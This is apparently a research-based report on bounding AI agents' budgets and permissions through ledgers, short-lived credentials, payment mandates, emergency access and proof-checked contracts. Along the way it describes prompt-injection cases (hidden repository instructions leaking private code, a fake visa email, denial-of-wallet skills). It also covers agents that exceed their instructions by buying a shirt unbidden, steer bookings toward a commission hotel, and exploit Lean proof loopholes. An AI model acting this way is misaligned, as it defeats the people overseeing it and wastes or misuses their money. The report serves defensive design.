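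CapLease also relies on accurate descriptions of what each tool does and where each instruction came from. Xu and colleagues tested this by deliberately introducing errors. With correct descriptions, none of 9,584 security cases led to an unsafe action. When they labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97% did. When they treated outside content as if it came from the user, 94% did. The budget rules still counted the approvals, but the system had approved actions it should have rejected.

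### What safety costs

Keeping uncertain payments charged leaves some money unused. This hardly matters for small payments. If the maintenance agent makes 200 one-dollar purchases and never learns the outcome of two, it loses the use of 2 dollars. But a single uncertain payment of 150 dollars for a software licence would lock up more than a third of the first tranche. Zhu and Wang recommend making large payments through services that can report the outcome, and giving each agent a share of the budget that reflects its expected needs.

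Automatically releasing old quarantined money, perhaps after a week, would have the same problem as the timeout refund, just with a longer timer. If the company needs the money, it can ask the supplier what happened, or the responsible employee can release part of the reserve for unexpected costs. Using the reserve leaves the uncertain payment charged, so the company still knows the most it could have spent.

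A system that blocks an agent should also tell it why. Xu and colleagues tested recovery on 100 tasks under attack. Agents safely completed 9 at first, 37 when the system returned a structured reason for each refusal, and 55 when they also used the reason to make a new plan. After a bare refusal, the maintenance agent might try another supplier and buy the same thing again, so a message that an earlier payment is still unresolved would be more useful.

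### A proposed common format

The ledgers described so far are specific to each system. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a common format and rules for budgets that several programs share. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted or endorsed. The September 2026 version expires on 13 March 2027, and Schrock intends it for experimental use.

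The proposal combines a signed receipt with a shared ledger. The receipt states what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when its authority ends. Only the ledger records how much of the budget is left. Schrock notes that the receipt can't enforce the budget by itself, because anyone can copy it and the copy will show the same limit.

Each action needs an identifier, and the ledger rejects a repeated identifier, whatever happened the first time. Just before the request goes to the outside service, the ledger checks that the authority is still valid and moves the money from reserved to consumed. From then on, the money counts as spent, even if nobody learns the outcome of the request.

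Schrock's rules return reserved money only if the request never reached the point of being sent. This is stricter than Zhu and Wang's design, which can return money after a proof that nothing happened. Schrock's rules also charge the full reservation, even when the action uses less. That suits purchases with a fixed price, but it would waste much of a budget for model calls, which often cost far less than their reservations. If the maintenance agent reserved 60 cents for a call that cost 36, the other 24 cents would not return to the budget.

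Delegation works the same way. The parent agent's ledger entry must show the money as consumed before a sub-agent's budget is created, and one entry can fund only one sub-agent. If the software crashes between these two steps, the parent has spent money on a budget that nobody can use yet, and the rules forbid an automatic refund.

The draft doesn't claim to prevent double spending between separate ledgers or while a program is offline. Every program that draws on the same budget must use the same ledger, and periodically copying balances between ledgers doesn't meet this requirement. If the maintenance company gave two data centres the same 400-dollar receipt and let each keep its own records, the company as a whole could spend 800 dollars, so it could only honestly describe the limit as 400 dollars per data centre.

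## Releasing permissions and payments

A ledger can enforce a dollar limit because spending uses up the money, but a permission remains after it is used. An agent that can write to production can do so a thousand times for a few cents. A permission therefore needs a scope that specifies which actions and systems it covers, an expiry time, a way for the issuer to revoke it early and, for some actions, a maximum number of uses.

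*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) puts limits like these into a signed record that a program can check. Like Schrock's proposal, it is one person's Internet-Draft, not a standard. In its examples, an agent that books travel may spend up to 500 dollars per transaction and take ten actions an hour, for eight hours. There is no separate limit on total spending, so at ten 500-dollar payments an hour, the agent could spend 40,000 dollars before the record expires. The example also marks the hourly limit as optional, so a service that doesn't recognise it can ignore it. A company could add a total spending limit to the record and track spending against it in its ledger.

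### Production access, from request to withdrawal

Under just-in-time release, an agent gets access only when it needs it and loses that access soon afterwards. For example, the maintenance agent would get access to the live system only when it has finished a bug fix and needs to install it.

1. The agent proposes one exact action, which is to install a particular version of the billing software. It doesn't ask for production access in general.
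2. The enforcement point checks the trigger. The test results, the reviewer's signature and a security scan less than a day old must all refer to that version.
3. The enforcement point creates a credential, a digital key that works only for this installation and expires after 15 minutes.
4. The company's installation software uses the credential, and the enforcement point reads the version number back from the live system.
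5. The enforcement point cancels the credential without waiting for the 15 minutes to pass, and records the request, the evidence and the result.

If the agent notices another bug after ten minutes, it has to start again at the first step. The agent never needs to see the credential, so it can't copy the credential or leave it in a file. The approval should allow one installation, no matter how many credentials the system issues. CapLease applies the same rule to transfers.

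*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also argues for deciding permissions at each tool call, because a broad credential granted at the start does little to show whether a particular action is part of the task.

Very short expiry times can be hard to arrange. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) note in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that GitHub can issue tokens for named code repositories that expire after an hour. A shorter limit requires either cancelling the token early or putting a program between the agent and GitHub. A cancellation takes time to reach every system, and requests already under way may still finish.

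Withdrawing access doesn't remove a faulty version, either, and faults often show up after the 15 minutes are over. When the company releases the first permission, it could also release a second that lasts a day and allows only a return to the previous version.

### Choosing permissions for each task

Somebody still has to decide which permissions a task needs. Companies usually give employees every permission their role might require, because choosing permissions for each task would take too long. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a small language model could choose an agent's permissions by reading the description of each task.

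The test used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task's label listed the fewest permissions it required, out of 15. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 scored 31. The model learned from 500 of the tasks and predicted the permissions for the other 100.

Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced the risk score by 27.9%, and adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. But removing permissions a task needs also lowers the score, so an agent with no permissions would achieve a 100% reduction. A more encouraging result is that only about 0.5 of the 4.9 points left on an average task came from permissions the task didn't need.

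However, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they required. Noyan had decided before the experiments that a system fit for real use must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a required permission and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of grants that were correct, averaged over the 15 permissions. Neither the small model nor Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger one, met both conditions at any setting.

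A missing permission doesn't have to end the task if the agent can ask a person for it. At Noyan's rate, the maintenance agent would ask during about five of the 20 tasks in its first tranche, few enough for someone to read each request properly. It is less certain how the model would perform under attack, because every task in the test was legitimate. Noyan warns that the model will grant too much access if an attacker has altered the task description. The maintenance agent's tasks start as bug reports, and outsiders may have written some of them. It would be safer to have an employee write the description the model reads and to keep production access outside the model's control.

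### Renting permissions by the minute

An agent may also discover during a task that it needs more access than anyone predicted. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving it a small set of permanent permissions and letting it rent others, within limits set by the owner. Each rented permission expires automatically. The rent comes out of a privilege budget, which is separate from money and refills over time. An agent that empties this budget loses all its rented permissions. The agent can see the rents before choosing an action, and it can return a permission early to stop the rent on it.

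The price per minute is

(Σ hᵢwᵢ) / (1 − φ)

where wᵢ is the power of permission i, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor hᵢ is at least 1 and rises with the number of recent requests. The fraction φ measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. If the owner has forbidden three properties from coming together, an agent with one of them pays 1.5 times the basic price and an agent with two pays 3 times. The system refuses the third at any price.

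In a simulated example, a coding agent has to repair a program that fails to build. It rents read access for 1.5 units a minute while it looks for the fault. After six minutes it adds write access, which raises the price to 14 units a minute, and six minutes later it returns both. The repair costs 93 units. Renting both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

In another part of the simulation, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight of 48 private repositories and keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes before its budget runs out. The ban on combining access to private code with permission to publish stops the agent from publishing the code, but the agent has had plenty of time to read it.

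Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the design, so the numbers are not evidence that it works. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to the prices. Without prices, agents often pick unnecessarily powerful tools. In a benchmark of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time.

The privilege budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but an agent can still do harm within those limits, for example by copying a customer database in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed ban, or a new approval for each use, wherever misuse would be irreversible. Production write access is one such case, so the maintenance company should keep the five-step process for it. Renting would suit read access to the company's other code.

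### Approvals that outlast their task

Just-in-time release fails if the agent's software saves an approval and applies it to later work. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that saved approvals could carry over to new tasks and sessions. It also measured the share of later actions that would normally have needed approval but no longer did. For Goose, which saves an approval for a whole tool, the share was 100% after one ordinary task. For Gemini CLI, which saves the name of the program a command runs, it was 84% after 64 tasks. Codex and OpenCode match commands more closely, and their shares were 12% and 11%.

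A controlled test by Zhang and colleagues used six models and 508 attack cases, in which text that the agent read was designed to make it do something harmful. An attack counted as successful only if it needed no new approval, so the success rate without saved approvals was zero by definition. After 64 ordinary tasks, the rate rose to 35.1% for the most affected model. It rose because the prompt that would have interrupted harmful actions no longer appeared, and generally not because the models attempted such actions more often. Two models stayed at or near zero throughout, and the table gives the range for the other four.

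| What a saved approval covers | Successful attacks after 64 tasks |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| The same tool within a limited set of resources | 1.6–11.6% |
| The same tool on exactly the same resource | 1.2–3.9% |
| Actions that fit a policy written for the current task (Progent) | 0–0.9% |
| The current task only (PAuth) | 0% |

Exact matching leaves some risk because the same command can do something different if the files it uses have changed. Limiting approvals to one task removed the risk in this test, but the user has to approve the same action in every new task.

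The zero baseline overstates how well the prompts protect users, because it assumes that users would refuse every harmful request, and most of Anthropic's testers approved one. The true increase in risk from saved approvals is therefore probably smaller than the increase shown in the table.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose themselves on 55 cases. Saved approvals raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points, with only small increases for Codex. Because the researchers chose the earlier tasks to produce the approvals each attack needed, the result shows what an attacker who can influence an agent's earlier work might achieve, but not how often this happens. The maintenance company can avoid most of the problem by tying each approval to one task and one version of the code, and deleting it when the task ends.

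Users can't always withdraw a permission themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research designs with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only six of the research designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork offered no way to withdraw access to a folder during a session, and the access was still there if a user reopened an old session.

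The research designs had stronger enforcement than the commercial agents. Twelve of the 21 designs used fixed rules or asked the user directly. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and review by a language model, which users had little control over. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although Michael and Roesner had selected "Needs approval". They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

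They ran these tests in May and June 2026 without access to the products' internal workings, and such products change often. A company can check its own agent by revoking a permission and then asking the agent to use it.

### Delegated and combined permissions

When the maintenance agent hands work to a sub-agent, it should pass on only the permissions the job needs, and never more than it has itself. If it can edit the billing code until five o'clock, it might let a sub-agent edit one file until three. Engineers call this attenuation. Permissions also differ from money in that the agent doesn't have to divide them among sub-agents, unless they allow only a limited number of uses. Ten sub-agents can all read the same code without using anything up.

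Many online services grant access through OAuth, a standard in which a program carries a token listing what it may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, and that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. They treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "only inside the company network", and check at every action that the agent's inherited authority is still valid. If the company withdraws the maintenance agent's access, its sub-agents lose theirs too, and nobody has to track down old tokens.

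Narrow permissions can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one sub-agent can read customer records and another can send external email. Each permission is reasonable for its job, but together the sub-agents could send the records to a stranger. The risk is greater if either also reads text from outsiders, because that text could contain instructions to send the records. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code.

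Their design forbids one session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The system keeps a record of what the agent has had access to even after the permission ends, because the information may still be in the model's context. Sub-agents share this history. The maintenance agent reads bug reports from outsiders, so once it opened customer records, it couldn't send any of its ten external emails in that session. Work that needs all three would require a specific exception from the owner.

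Noyan tested simpler rules that ban pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. When the prediction model was working, it never granted a banned pair, so the rules had no effect. With the model switched off, the rules lowered the risk score of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions, but the rules had removed one in advance because the department had both. Noyan suggests waiting until the agent has used one permission and then refusing the other, but hasn't tested this. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limits on combined access among the main unsolved problems.

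### Payment mandates

A payment needs permission as well as money. Card systems were designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces that click with mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy. Google announced AP2 in 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate. The merchant uses the checkout mandate to see what the agent may buy, and the companies handling the money use the payment mandate to see what the agent may pay. Each can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one finished order, while an open mandate contains only the conditions an order must meet.

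A user who is present signs the closed mandates after seeing the finished order, while a user who will be away signs open mandates in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for at most $1,000. The open mandates identify the agent's signing key, so no other program can use them. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the user's open ones. Three parties then check the mandates.

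| Party | What it checks when the user is away |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The order is the one it issued and meets the user's conditions for the purchase |
| Credential provider, which supplies the payment details, and the card network if there is one | The payment meets the user's conditions, such as the budget and the permitted cards |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment details are valid for this order |

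AP2 requires ordinary software to make these checks, even if a merchant uses a language model for other work. The screen where the user approves the mandates can't rely on a language model either. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the conditions may require the user to come back and confirm.

Suppose the maintenance agent may need a testing service over the weekend. On Friday, an employee signs open mandates that allow it to buy a one-month licence from a named supplier, for at most 60 dollars on the company card, until Sunday night. The company should reserve the 60 dollars in its ledger at once, because each merchant sees only its own sale and five such mandates could commit 300 dollars without any merchant noticing.

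Under AP2, an agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another until it receives a signed rejection. If the reply gets lost, the agent has to stop, which avoids the double payment that the ledger also guards against. But AP2 places this duty on the shopping agent, which it elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. The company should ask its credential provider whether the provider also blocks repeated use of an open mandate.

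A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent understood the request. The agent drafts the mandates from its own interpretation, and a user who skims the screen may sign one that contains a mistake. The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the maintenance agent hands a purchase to a sub-agent, an employee would do better to sign a new mandate for the sub-agent's own key.

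*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access to the shop's checkout the user approved weeks earlier. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment company may all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the payment to the instruction. Luitel recommends that every company attach the same task reference to its records and that the shop check the user's signed limits before completing the sale.

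AP2 provides some of this evidence, but Luitel points out that it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep their records, or how users can get them. The specification excludes dispute resolution and record-keeping from its scope. A company that lets agents pay should therefore keep its own copies of the mandates and receipts, and state in its contracts who pays for an unauthorised purchase.

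### Emergency access

Sometimes an action can't wait for the normal trigger. Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, is a permission that somebody can release by declaring an emergency. Hospitals use it to let doctors open the records of patients they don't usually treat, and cloud operators use it when an engineer can't reach a broken system normally.

In the maintenance example, the urgent security fix breaks some of the tests that the production trigger requires, so the agent can't install it. The company could name two employees who may declare an emergency. The agent can ask them to, but neither its request nor a warning in a bug report counts as a declaration. Before declaring an emergency, the employee should confirm the flaw on the supplier's website, because an attacker could easily use a fake security notice to get one declared.

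The declaration should waive as little as possible. In this case, it could waive the named tests that the fix breaks but still require the other tests, the reviewer's signature and the security scan. It would allow one installation of one version and expire automatically after two hours. If the agent's software saved the approval for later tasks, the company would have the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe, but with a more powerful permission.

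Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a request that exceeds an agent's privilege budget goes to the owner, who can approve a top-up. The system logs the top-up, limits it to the approved permissions in that session and task, and cancels it when they expire. In the simulated attack, the owner received one combined request for 22 private repositories, which looked strange during a task to summarise bug reports. The owner didn't answer, and the request lapsed after 30 minutes. No top-up can override a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues want the explanation the owner reads to come from the system's records, because a hidden instruction could have shaped the agent's account.

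The log should record who declared the emergency and why, which checks they waived, what the agent did, and when the access ended. Neither the agent nor the person who made the declaration should be able to edit it, and a different employee should review it the next working day.

Staff who are tired of waiting are the most likely to misuse emergency declarations. If a declaration takes two minutes and an ordinary review takes two days, people will declare emergencies to skip the review. The company should count these declarations. One emergency among 20 installations in a month is plausible, but six would suggest that staff are avoiding the review or that the review is too slow. A faster review for small fixes would remove much of the temptation. Making emergencies harder to declare would not fix a slow review and could delay a real repair.

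## Requiring a proof before each action

In the designs so far, somebody sets rules in advance for which actions are acceptable, and the enforcement point applies them. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties instead write down only what must stay true, and the agent has to prove before each action that the action will keep it true.

A proof here is a mathematical argument written in a formal language so that a program can check it line by line. Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They take the idea of requiring a proof from proof-carrying code, a 1997 proposal in which a program comes with a proof of its safety, which the recipient checks before running the program. The agent has to find the proof, which is usually much harder than checking it.

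### From clauses to a checked call

The parties sign a contract containing a goal and clauses that must hold at every moment. The contract ends successfully once the agent proves the goal. The agent runs inside isolated software called the Airlock, which enforces the contract. The Airlock holds the money and passwords, and the agent can affect the outside world only through the tools in the contract. Each tool has a model, a description of everything that might happen during a call, including failures and changes the call didn't cause.

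When the agent proposes a call, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, which is roughly that every outcome the model allows will satisfy the clauses, whatever the facts the agent cannot see turn out to be. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise, it runs nothing and returns an error message, and the agent can try a different proof or action.

The Airlock has to write the statement itself, because an agent that could choose the statement might prove something true but irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that exploited notation changes in a system for submitting Lean proofs. *SafeVerify*, a tool that compares submitted Lean code with a fixed specification, also guards against extra axioms, assumptions that Lean accepts without proof.

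Finding a proof takes time, and prices or balances may change while the agent searches. Meanwhile, the Airlock keeps running its routine checks. The agent states how many of these checks its proof allows for, and the proof has to cover anything that could change during them. If the proof isn't ready after that many checks, the request lapses.

### Permission lists and blockchain contracts

A list of permitted actions can exclude safe ones. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a 2,000-euro budget for three hotel nights. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros protects the budget but rejects a plan of 900, 500 and 500 euros, which costs 1,900. With a proof requirement, the agent can book the 900-euro night by proving that the total stays within the budget.

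This example flatters the proof requirement, because a running total would accept the same plan. In the payment ledger that Ciliberto and colleagues work through, the statement to prove reduces to

reserved so far + new payment limit ≤ budget

The maintenance agent's enforcement point already checks this when it makes a reservation, and it doesn't need a proof to do the addition.

Proofs have a clearer advantage when no program can decide every case. Suppose the maintenance agent writes a script to reorganise the customer database, and the company wants to be sure no customer's balance changes. No program can correctly decide whether this holds for every script, but the agent may be able to prove it for the script it wrote. Ciliberto and colleagues show that when the statements are undecidable, any safe rule that a program can always decide must reject some safe calls. A proof requirement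 can allow those calls if the agent finds the proofs.

The proposal also resembles a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers) and can release money automatically. A smart contract controls entries on that record. The Airlock controls the tool that sends email, so it can stop an agent from emailing a passport to a stranger, which a smart contract cannot do. The Airlock could still use a blockchain to make payments.

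A smart contract may be enough when the product is itself a proof. *SafeVerify* checks proofs for a marketplace where smart contracts offer bounties for theorems. Buyers there don't have to verify facts about the outside world, such as whether a hotel is really holding a room.

### The travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which works for the agency.

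| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Spending | At most 2,000 euros in commitments, including fees |
| Passport | The agent may send it only to the named consulate |
| Hotels | Each must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Escrow | 300 euros, separate from the travel budget |
| Refund | The family gets the escrow back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

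No formula can calculate whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint a judge, which Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. Here, the expert is a language model that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The parties fix the model and its prompt at signing.

In the illustrated session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking satisfies the clauses. It asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock returns the recorded verdict instead of running the model again. The agent then gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and books a night there for 900 euros.

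Recording the verdict stops the agent from repeating the question until the model happens to give a higher rating, but only while the evidence stays the same. If the agent could submit new photos at any time, it could keep asking, so the contract should specify who supplies the evidence and what justifies a new rating. A hotel can also write its description to get a higher rating from the model, and recording the verdict would then preserve the inflated rating.

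Next, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with a new address for the passport. The Airlock rejects the agent's call to send it there because the address isn't the consulate's, without recognising the email as an attack. It also rejects the agent's first claim for its fee because the visa is still pending. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves the goal and the Airlock releases the 300 euros. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't withhold the money after the agency has done the work.

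*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes releasing an escrowed payment unless somebody challenges it with evidence of fraud during a set period. This avoids the need for a formal proof of completion, but the customer has to notice a problem in time.

Both sides still bear some risk. The agency loses its fee if the consulate refuses the visa, even if the agency did everything properly. It also loses the fee if it finishes the job but cannot prove it before the deadline. After a refusal, the family may still owe up to 2,000 euros for hotels, because the refund covers only the escrow.

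The maintenance company could use the same arrangement if it hired an outside firm's agent. It would place the $450 second tranche in escrow, to be released on proof that the build server has recorded passing tests and the reviewer's signature for the same version. For its own agent, the company can check those two records directly.

### Costs that grow while the agent does nothing

A ledger can reserve money for a model call because the call has a maximum cost. A rented machine has no maximum cost because it adds to the bill until somebody stops it. Refusing the agent's next request doesn't stop the charges, because the machine keeps running without further requests. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore give the Airlock a controller that checks the bill at intervals and can stop the jobs itself.

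The controller has to act before the money runs out, because stopping takes time. Let b be the current bill, r the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, p the time between checks, d the longest time a shutdown can take, and B the limit. If the controller waits until the next check, the bill can reach b + rp. If it then starts a shutdown, the jobs can add another rd before they stop. The controller can therefore wait only if

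b + r(p + d) ≤ B

If a check fails this test, the controller stops the jobs immediately. It has enough money to do so because the previous check passed, which ensured that at least rd would remain for the shutdown.

Suppose the maintenance agent rents six test machines at 2 dollars an hour each, so r is 12 dollars an hour. The controller checks every 30 minutes, and a shutdown takes up to 10 minutes. The margin r(p + d) is then 8 dollars, and the limit is the first tranche of 400 dollars.

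| Time | Bill | Bill plus margin | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | $385.50 | $393.50 | Waits |
| 2:30 | $391.50 | $399.50 | Waits |
| 3:00 | $397.50 | $405.50 | Starts the shutdown |
| 3:10 | $399.50 | | The machines have stopped |

A controller that acted only once the bill reached $400 would have waited at 3:00, acted at 3:30 when the bill was $403.50, and ended with a final bill of $405.50.

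A call that starts more jobs must leave enough money to stop them, but not necessarily enough to run them for another interval. At 2:30, the agent could prove that renting six more machines is safe, because the bill is $391.50 and a shutdown at the doubled rate would cost $4. But the controller would then need a $16 margin to let the machines run for another interval, so it would stop all twelve at its next step. The agent should therefore plan for the larger margin.

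The calculation assumes that the controller reads the current bill. If that bill were 24 hours old, the machines could have added another 288 dollars since then, and the controller would have to stop them once the reported bill passed 104 dollars. It would be better to calculate the bill from the company's own record of which machines are running and what they cost.

By the same reasoning, the controller can wait only if the current time plus p + d is no later than the deadline. If only the money test fails, the controller can stop the jobs and leave the contract open for other work. If the time test fails, it stops the jobs and closes the contract.

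### What the proofs cover

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. They also prove that the standard contract can have only one of three outcomes: it never starts, it settles after a proof of the goal, or it terminates under the agreed conditions. If it has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. They do not prove that the agent will finish the job or that a bank will complete the transfer.

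They report formalising the framework in Lean 4, and say their public repository contains the checked proofs, matches them to the paper's results and explains how to repeat the checks. The paper doesn't list which theorems Lean has checked. The proofs in the travel session are schematic, so the session illustrates the design but doesn't test a working travel agent.

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't check that the assumptions hold for a real hotel or bank. The tool models have to include everything that can happen. If the cloud provider in the illustration rounds each machine's time up to a full hour, the final bill could exceed 400 dollars even though every proof was valid. A genuine booking confirmation proves that the hotel sent it, but the hotel may still give the room to someone else.

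Like any enforcement point, the Airlock works only if the agent can't bypass it. In a contract between two companies, each side also needs to know that the Airlock is running the agreed software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes one way to show this, by running an agent and its safety checks in a protected part of a computer that signs a record of the code it ran. The record identifies the code, but the code could still contain a bad rule.

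Finally, the clauses have to match what the parties meant. The travel contract's goal requires a hotel for each night but doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city. An agent could book hotels in three cities a thousand kilometres apart, prove the goal and collect its fee. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other agents to search for such loopholes before the parties sign, but they haven't tested this.

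Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, provide some evidence of how large this gap can be. They took three customer-service policies, wrote the parts that software could enforce as Lean rules, and tested five language models on simulated requests. A language-model judge found a breach of the full written policy in 9.7% of sessions without the rules and in about 6% with them. The judge makes mistakes, so the figures are approximate, but agents can evidently obey every formal rule and still appear to break the policy.

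### What proofs cost, and when a rule is enough

Ciliberto and colleagues don't measure how long agents take to find proofs, how often they fail or what resources the search uses. They expect many proofs to be routine arithmetic that Lean can complete automatically, and hope that reusable modules for common tools such as payments will reduce the remaining work. They accept that no general method can settle every statement their contracts allow, and that a proof may exist but take too long to find. An agent that can't find a proof stays within the clauses but doesn't get the work done.

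The closest measurement comes from Sankar and colleagues, whose system can search for a corrected version of a rejected call and prove that the rules allow it. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units, the search could reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40. It found a proved correction for 88 of 252 recorded rejections caused by a wrong value in the call, with a median time of 2 milliseconds. The search tried a limited set of changes against fairly simple rules, and it ran after the sessions had ended. The result suggests that easy proofs take little time, but it gives little indication of how long it would take to prove that a database script preserves every balance.

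The main system that Sankar and colleagues built evaluates each call against the rules, without requiring a proof for each one. They proved once, beforehand, that the program applying the rules matches the rules' formal meaning. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something when they ran without the system, and none when they ran with it. Task success was 72.7% without the rules and 70.9% when the system explained its refusals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

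Strict rules can still prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. In a separate set of attack tests, Sankar and colleagues gave agents no permission to change anything, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, although it stayed the same in the telecom tests, where those tasks didn't require changing anything.

Two other systems also complete their proofs in advance. *Tether* (2026) uses a language model to write a Lean proof that a policy's guarantees hold over action sequences of any length. A company could use this to check that a policy never lets secret data reach the agent. *Agenra* (2026) is closer to a budget. Its Lean program deducts from a quota and uses up an approval before each tool runs, and its developers proved properties of that program beforehand. The program can confirm that an approval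 exists, but not that the reviewer judged correctly.

Ordinary checks are enough for the maintenance agent's dollar limit, tool-call limit and list of permitted recipients, and the company could have the program that applies these checks proved correct once. The margin for rented machines is also a single line of arithmetic. A proof for each action is worth considering for something like the database script, where a mistake would be serious and no simple rule can separate safe scripts from unsafe ones. Even then, the company would need an accurate formal model of its database, and it should try the method on a few old scripts to see whether the agent can produce the proofs at a reasonable cost.

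## Resisting attacks and testing the budget

An outsider can waste the budget of even an agent that can prove every action safe, by making a harmless job take far more steps than it needs. Outsiders can also forge the evidence for a trigger and release money the agent hasn't earned, and the agent itself may find a way around its limits. A spending cap limits the cost of wasted steps, but it can't detect forged evidence or stop an agent from using resources that the enforcement point doesn't control.

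### Attacks that run up the cost

An agent uses tools and text from other people, and the company pays for the model to read whatever comes back. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a denial of wallet. An attacker who controls just one tool that the agent already uses can carry out the attack without the company's passwords or access to its machines.

Because the agent's software resends the conversation at every step, the cost grows much faster than the number of calls. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, express this as a formula. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool reply adds T tokens, then over N calls the model reads a total of

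N · P + T · N(N − 1)/2

tokens. With a 2,000-token prompt and 5,000-token replies, ten calls read 245,000 tokens, which cost about 74 cents at the invented price of 3 dollars per million. Forty calls read 3.98 million tokens and cost $11.94. Four times as many calls cost about sixteen times as much, which is why these attacks try to keep the agent going.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the largest published increase. They altered ordinary tools so that an agent had to complete a series of long, unnecessary steps before it got the normal answer. They tested six models on 464 requests in a simulator. With Mistral Large on one set of tasks, the average output rose from 87 tokens per request to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase for any model was about 66-fold. In 76 to 96% of requests, depending on the model and the task set, the attack worked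 and the user still got a correct answer.

The 658-fold increase is in output tokens, not dollars, and it is so large partly because the starting output is only 87 tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, the cost of that output rises from about a tenth of a cent to 86 cents.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack outside a simulator. They gave a malicious skill to OpenClaw, an agent program that people extend with downloadable packages called skills.

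| Model | Cost of an ordinary request | Cost under the heaviest attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9 cents | 28.6 cents | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 cents | 2.3 cents | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.7 cents | $1.01 | 5.4 times |

These are upper estimates, because they leave out discounts for repeated input. The increases are smaller than in the simulator partly because a real agent already reads 13,000 to 61,000 tokens for an ordinary request. Some agents also wrote short scripts for the repetitive work, which kept their output low, but the growing conversation still cost money at each step. Under the heaviest attack, Claude did not return the expected result, though a user would have paid five times the usual price.

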